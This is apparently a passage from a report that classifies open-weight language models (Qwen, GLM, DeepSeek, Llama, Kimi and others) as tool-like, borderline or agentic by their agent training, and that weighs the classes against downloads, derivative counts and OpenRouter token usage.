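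The argument for calling it borderline depends on what the model learned to imitate. Bengio and colleagues regard a model trained only to match human text as having no goals of its own. But language models wrote the synthetic trajectories, often models that had been rewarded for finishing tasks, so a checkpoint that learns to continue them has learned to predict an agent's next move. It may also have learned the exact format of a tool call, as K2-Horizon's checkpoints did.

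A base checkpoint is therefore borderline if its developer trained it on trajectories in a tool-call format, and tool-like otherwise. K2-Horizon's late checkpoints are borderline because documented evidence shows that they were trained this way. The GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 checkpoints from the end of mid-training are provisionally borderline because their developers don't specify the format of the trajectories.

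The label "base" doesn't show whether a model has been trained on agent data, because Zhipu has used it for weights from both before mid-training (GLM-4.5) and after it (GLM-5). The GLM-5 Team also trained its base model on another 20 billion tokens of mid-training data to adapt it to an attention method that needs less compute. Anyone who wants a base model without agent data would do better with a checkpoint from before mid-training or an older family.

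### Students of another model

DeepSeek trained several Qwen and Llama models to imitate R1. Two of these distillations, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, are among the most downloaded models of their size.

DeepSeek's distilled models arguably belong in the borderline class because of their starting weights. The instruct versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 pass the interface rule, and if DeepSeek started from an instruct version, the distilled model may have kept some of its ability to use tools. Meta's tool-call format might still work with the distilled Llama model.

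The R1 distillations are provisionally tool-like, because the case for that class is stronger. They learned from a teacher that had no tools and whose training conversations were nearly all one question and one answer. New training can also erase old skills, as it did with GLM-4.6's software repair in the *daVinci-Agency* tests. The smallest R1 distillation did badly at function calling in the Qwen team's comparison.

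The same principle applies to students of agentic teachers. A student can learn a tool-call format by copying its teacher's text, but that doesn't mean the student was itself rewarded for using the format. The six smaller Qwen3 models are borderline for this reason.

GLM-4.5 is the obvious objection, since it also learned its agent skills by copying teacher models. It counts as agentic only because Zhipu trained those teachers as steps towards that release. Selecting which examples a student copies can also have some of the effect of a reward. The GLM-4.5 Team dropped the half of its prompts that produced the shortest responses, and training on the rest improved results on mathematics and science by 2 to 4%. A student that copies only the best attempts of a teacher trained with rewards gets much of the benefit of those rewards.

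### Small agents and large chat models

Agent training doesn't make a small model better than a large one. In Moonshot's tests, DeepSeek-V3-0324 did better than the agentic Qwen3-235B at software repair with tools and at customer service. DeepSeek-V3-0324 has no documented agent training, but it has nearly three times as many parameters. The lack of long reasoning probably hurt Qwen3 more, however.

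This can happen even when agent training works. Suppose a small agent makes a mistake in 10% of its steps but notices and repairs 70% of those mistakes. Lasting mistakes then occur in 3% of steps, so it finishes 0.97¹⁵, or about 63%, of 15-step tasks. A large chat model that never repairs its mistakes finishes the same share if it makes them in 3% of its steps, and about 74% if it makes them in 2%.

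One could argue that the labels should be swapped in such cases. The class is supposed to forecast what people will build with a release, and calling the smaller model agentic misleads people who want a working agent, because they would do better with the larger one.

But classes based on success rates would change with every new benchmark and scaffold, and would mostly measure model size. Agent training also matters for reasons other than success. A small agent that fails halfway through a task has already run half of its commands, and Bengio's concern is what a model was rewarded for, whether or not it succeeds. The small model therefore stays agentic, and the large one stays in whatever class its own training supports. Anyone choosing between them should look at scores with tools as well as the class.

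### Downloads by class

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face, where most developers publish their weights. It lists the ten most downloaded models in each of seven size ranges as of 23 May 2026. Of those 70 models, 46 can be sorted, including the two R1 distillations. Most of the other 24 are Google's Gemma models, Llama 3.2 or models that read images.

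| Class | Names on the list | Downloads (millions) | Share of sorted downloads | Most downloaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-like, finished models | 10 | 219 | 14% | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 |
| Tool-like, base checkpoints | 6 | 123 | 8% | Llama 3 8B |
| Borderline | 19 | 1,062 | 66% | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
| Agentic | 8 | 184 | 11% | gpt-oss-20b |
| Undecided | 3 | 15 | 1% | Mixtral 8x22B Instruct |

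Under the interface rule alone, 78% of these downloads would be of agentic models, compared with 11% under the training rule alone.

The gap comes mostly from small models. Below 10 billion parameters, the list has no agentic releases, and borderline models account for 83% of the sorted downloads. Above 100 billion parameters, agentic releases account for about half of the sorted downloads and borderline models for almost none.

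If distillation from an agentic teacher counted as agentic training, the agentic share would rise from 11% to 29%. The increase is large because the list includes five of the six smaller Qwen3 models from April 2025, which together have 274 million downloads, more than the whole agentic class.

The list understates recent releases, because older ones have had more time to collect downloads. Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 didn't make it, so neither appears to have passed the 3.8 million downloads of the last model in their size range. Lambert and Brand correct for age and size with a measure they call relative adoption:

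RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

D is the number of downloads of model m in the t days after its release, and C₁₀ is the number for the tenth most downloaded model in the same size range b at the same age. Qwen3.5-4B had 6.3 million downloads after 60 days, and the tenth-place model had about 1.5 million at that age, so Qwen3.5-4B's score was about 4.

Most of the large agentic releases do well on this measure. gpt-oss-120b scored 20.3 after 180 days. GLM-5 scored 20.2 after 30 days but fell to 7.4 by day 90. Kimi K2.5 rose from 1.6 after a week to 9.6 after 90 days. But DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed below 1 throughout the period Lambert and Brand monitored.

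### What a download is

Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download. Automated tests and bots fetch small models repeatedly. A script that downloads Qwen3-0.6B every hour adds 8,760 downloads a year, while a hospital that downloads R1 once and uses it every day adds one. The count also leaves out downloads from other sites, such as China's ModelScope, and may miss use of copies that cloud companies keep.

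Some download counts look odd as measures of use. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B had 20.6 million downloads, though it needs a rack of expensive hardware and doesn't follow instructions well. The instruct version, which people can talk to, had 3.9 million.

Download totals also differ between sources. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) report more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 in 2025 alone. Lambert and Brand, who filtered out suspicious spikes in the older data, count 476 million for the entire Llama family up to March 2026. Praas and colleagues took their figures from a public dashboard that accompanies *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which warns that the dashboard's data is less precise than the paper's own deduplicated data.

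Fortune (2026) reported a still larger figure, Alibaba's claim of more than 3 billion downloads of its open-weight models in six months. Lambert and Brand counted 153.6 million Qwen downloads in February, a pace that would give about 0.9 billion in six months. Alibaba's figure may cover many models they don't track, and their monthly count may have risen since. All these sources put Qwen well ahead of Llama, so the ranking is much more reliable than the totals.

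Above all, download counts don't show how people use a model. The same file can run a chat window, an agent or a classroom exercise.

### Derivatives

People who modify a model usually publish the result as a derivative, labelled with the original model's name. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives in March. By the summer the count was 151,448, or 4.7 times the number built on Llama, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. Lambert and Brand estimate that Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

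These counts are by family, so they can't be divided exactly among the classes. Most of Qwen's sorted downloads are borderline, and its derivatives probably are too. That would make the borderline class the most common starting point for new models, which matters because a borderline model needs only more training to become an agent.

Many derivatives aren't meaningfully new models, however. Some only compress or repackage the weights to run on an ordinary computer, and these copies keep the original model's class. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the summer report, counts 28,531 Qwen copies repackaged in one popular format. If the 151,448 includes them, they make up nearly a fifth of it. Lambert and Brand exclude such copies, along with derivatives that have five downloads or fewer.

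### Tokens served

OpenRouter's records measure the text that models process, and they differ greatly from the download counts. By March 2026 Llama had the second most downloads of any open family, but its share of the tokens processed by OpenRouter's ten most used open models each month had fallen from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August 2025, when no Llama model was among the ten. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 accounted for up to 75.6% of those tokens in June 2025. Both are tool-like, so in mid-2025 most of the heavy use of large open models on OpenRouter was of models with no documented agent training.

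Tool use has since grown. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, measure the share of OpenRouter's tokens in responses that end in a tool call. The share rose from 0.3% in January 2025 to 8.5% that September, 21.5% in December and 76.8% by September 2026. The figures combine open and closed models, so they don't show how much of the growth came from open ones.

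Borri and colleagues' definition is close to the interface rule, but it applies to individual responses instead of model releases. A response counts as agentic if it ends in a tool call, whether the model is checking the weather once or is on the fortieth step of a software repair.

Token counts also overstate the number of agentic jobs, because a scaffold resends the history at every turn. In a sample of OpenRouter requests from June to October 2026, agent tasks and coding each used about a third of the tokens. Agent requests averaged 48,282 tokens, coding requests 61,007 and other requests 9,477. Dividing each category's share of tokens by its average request size gives about 15% of requests for agent tasks, 11% for coding and 74% for everything else.

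Weighting models by spending gives a third answer. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), which also uses OpenRouter data, finds that open-weight models earn about 15% of the dollars spent, roughly a third of their share of tokens, presumably because they are cheaper per token.

Borri and colleagues estimate that OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's AI tokens, and its customers are people who chose to pay for a hosted model. Open weights also run on laptops and phones and in company data centres, where nobody counts the tokens. Small borderline models are the most likely to run there, so the class with the most downloads is also the one whose use is hardest to measure.
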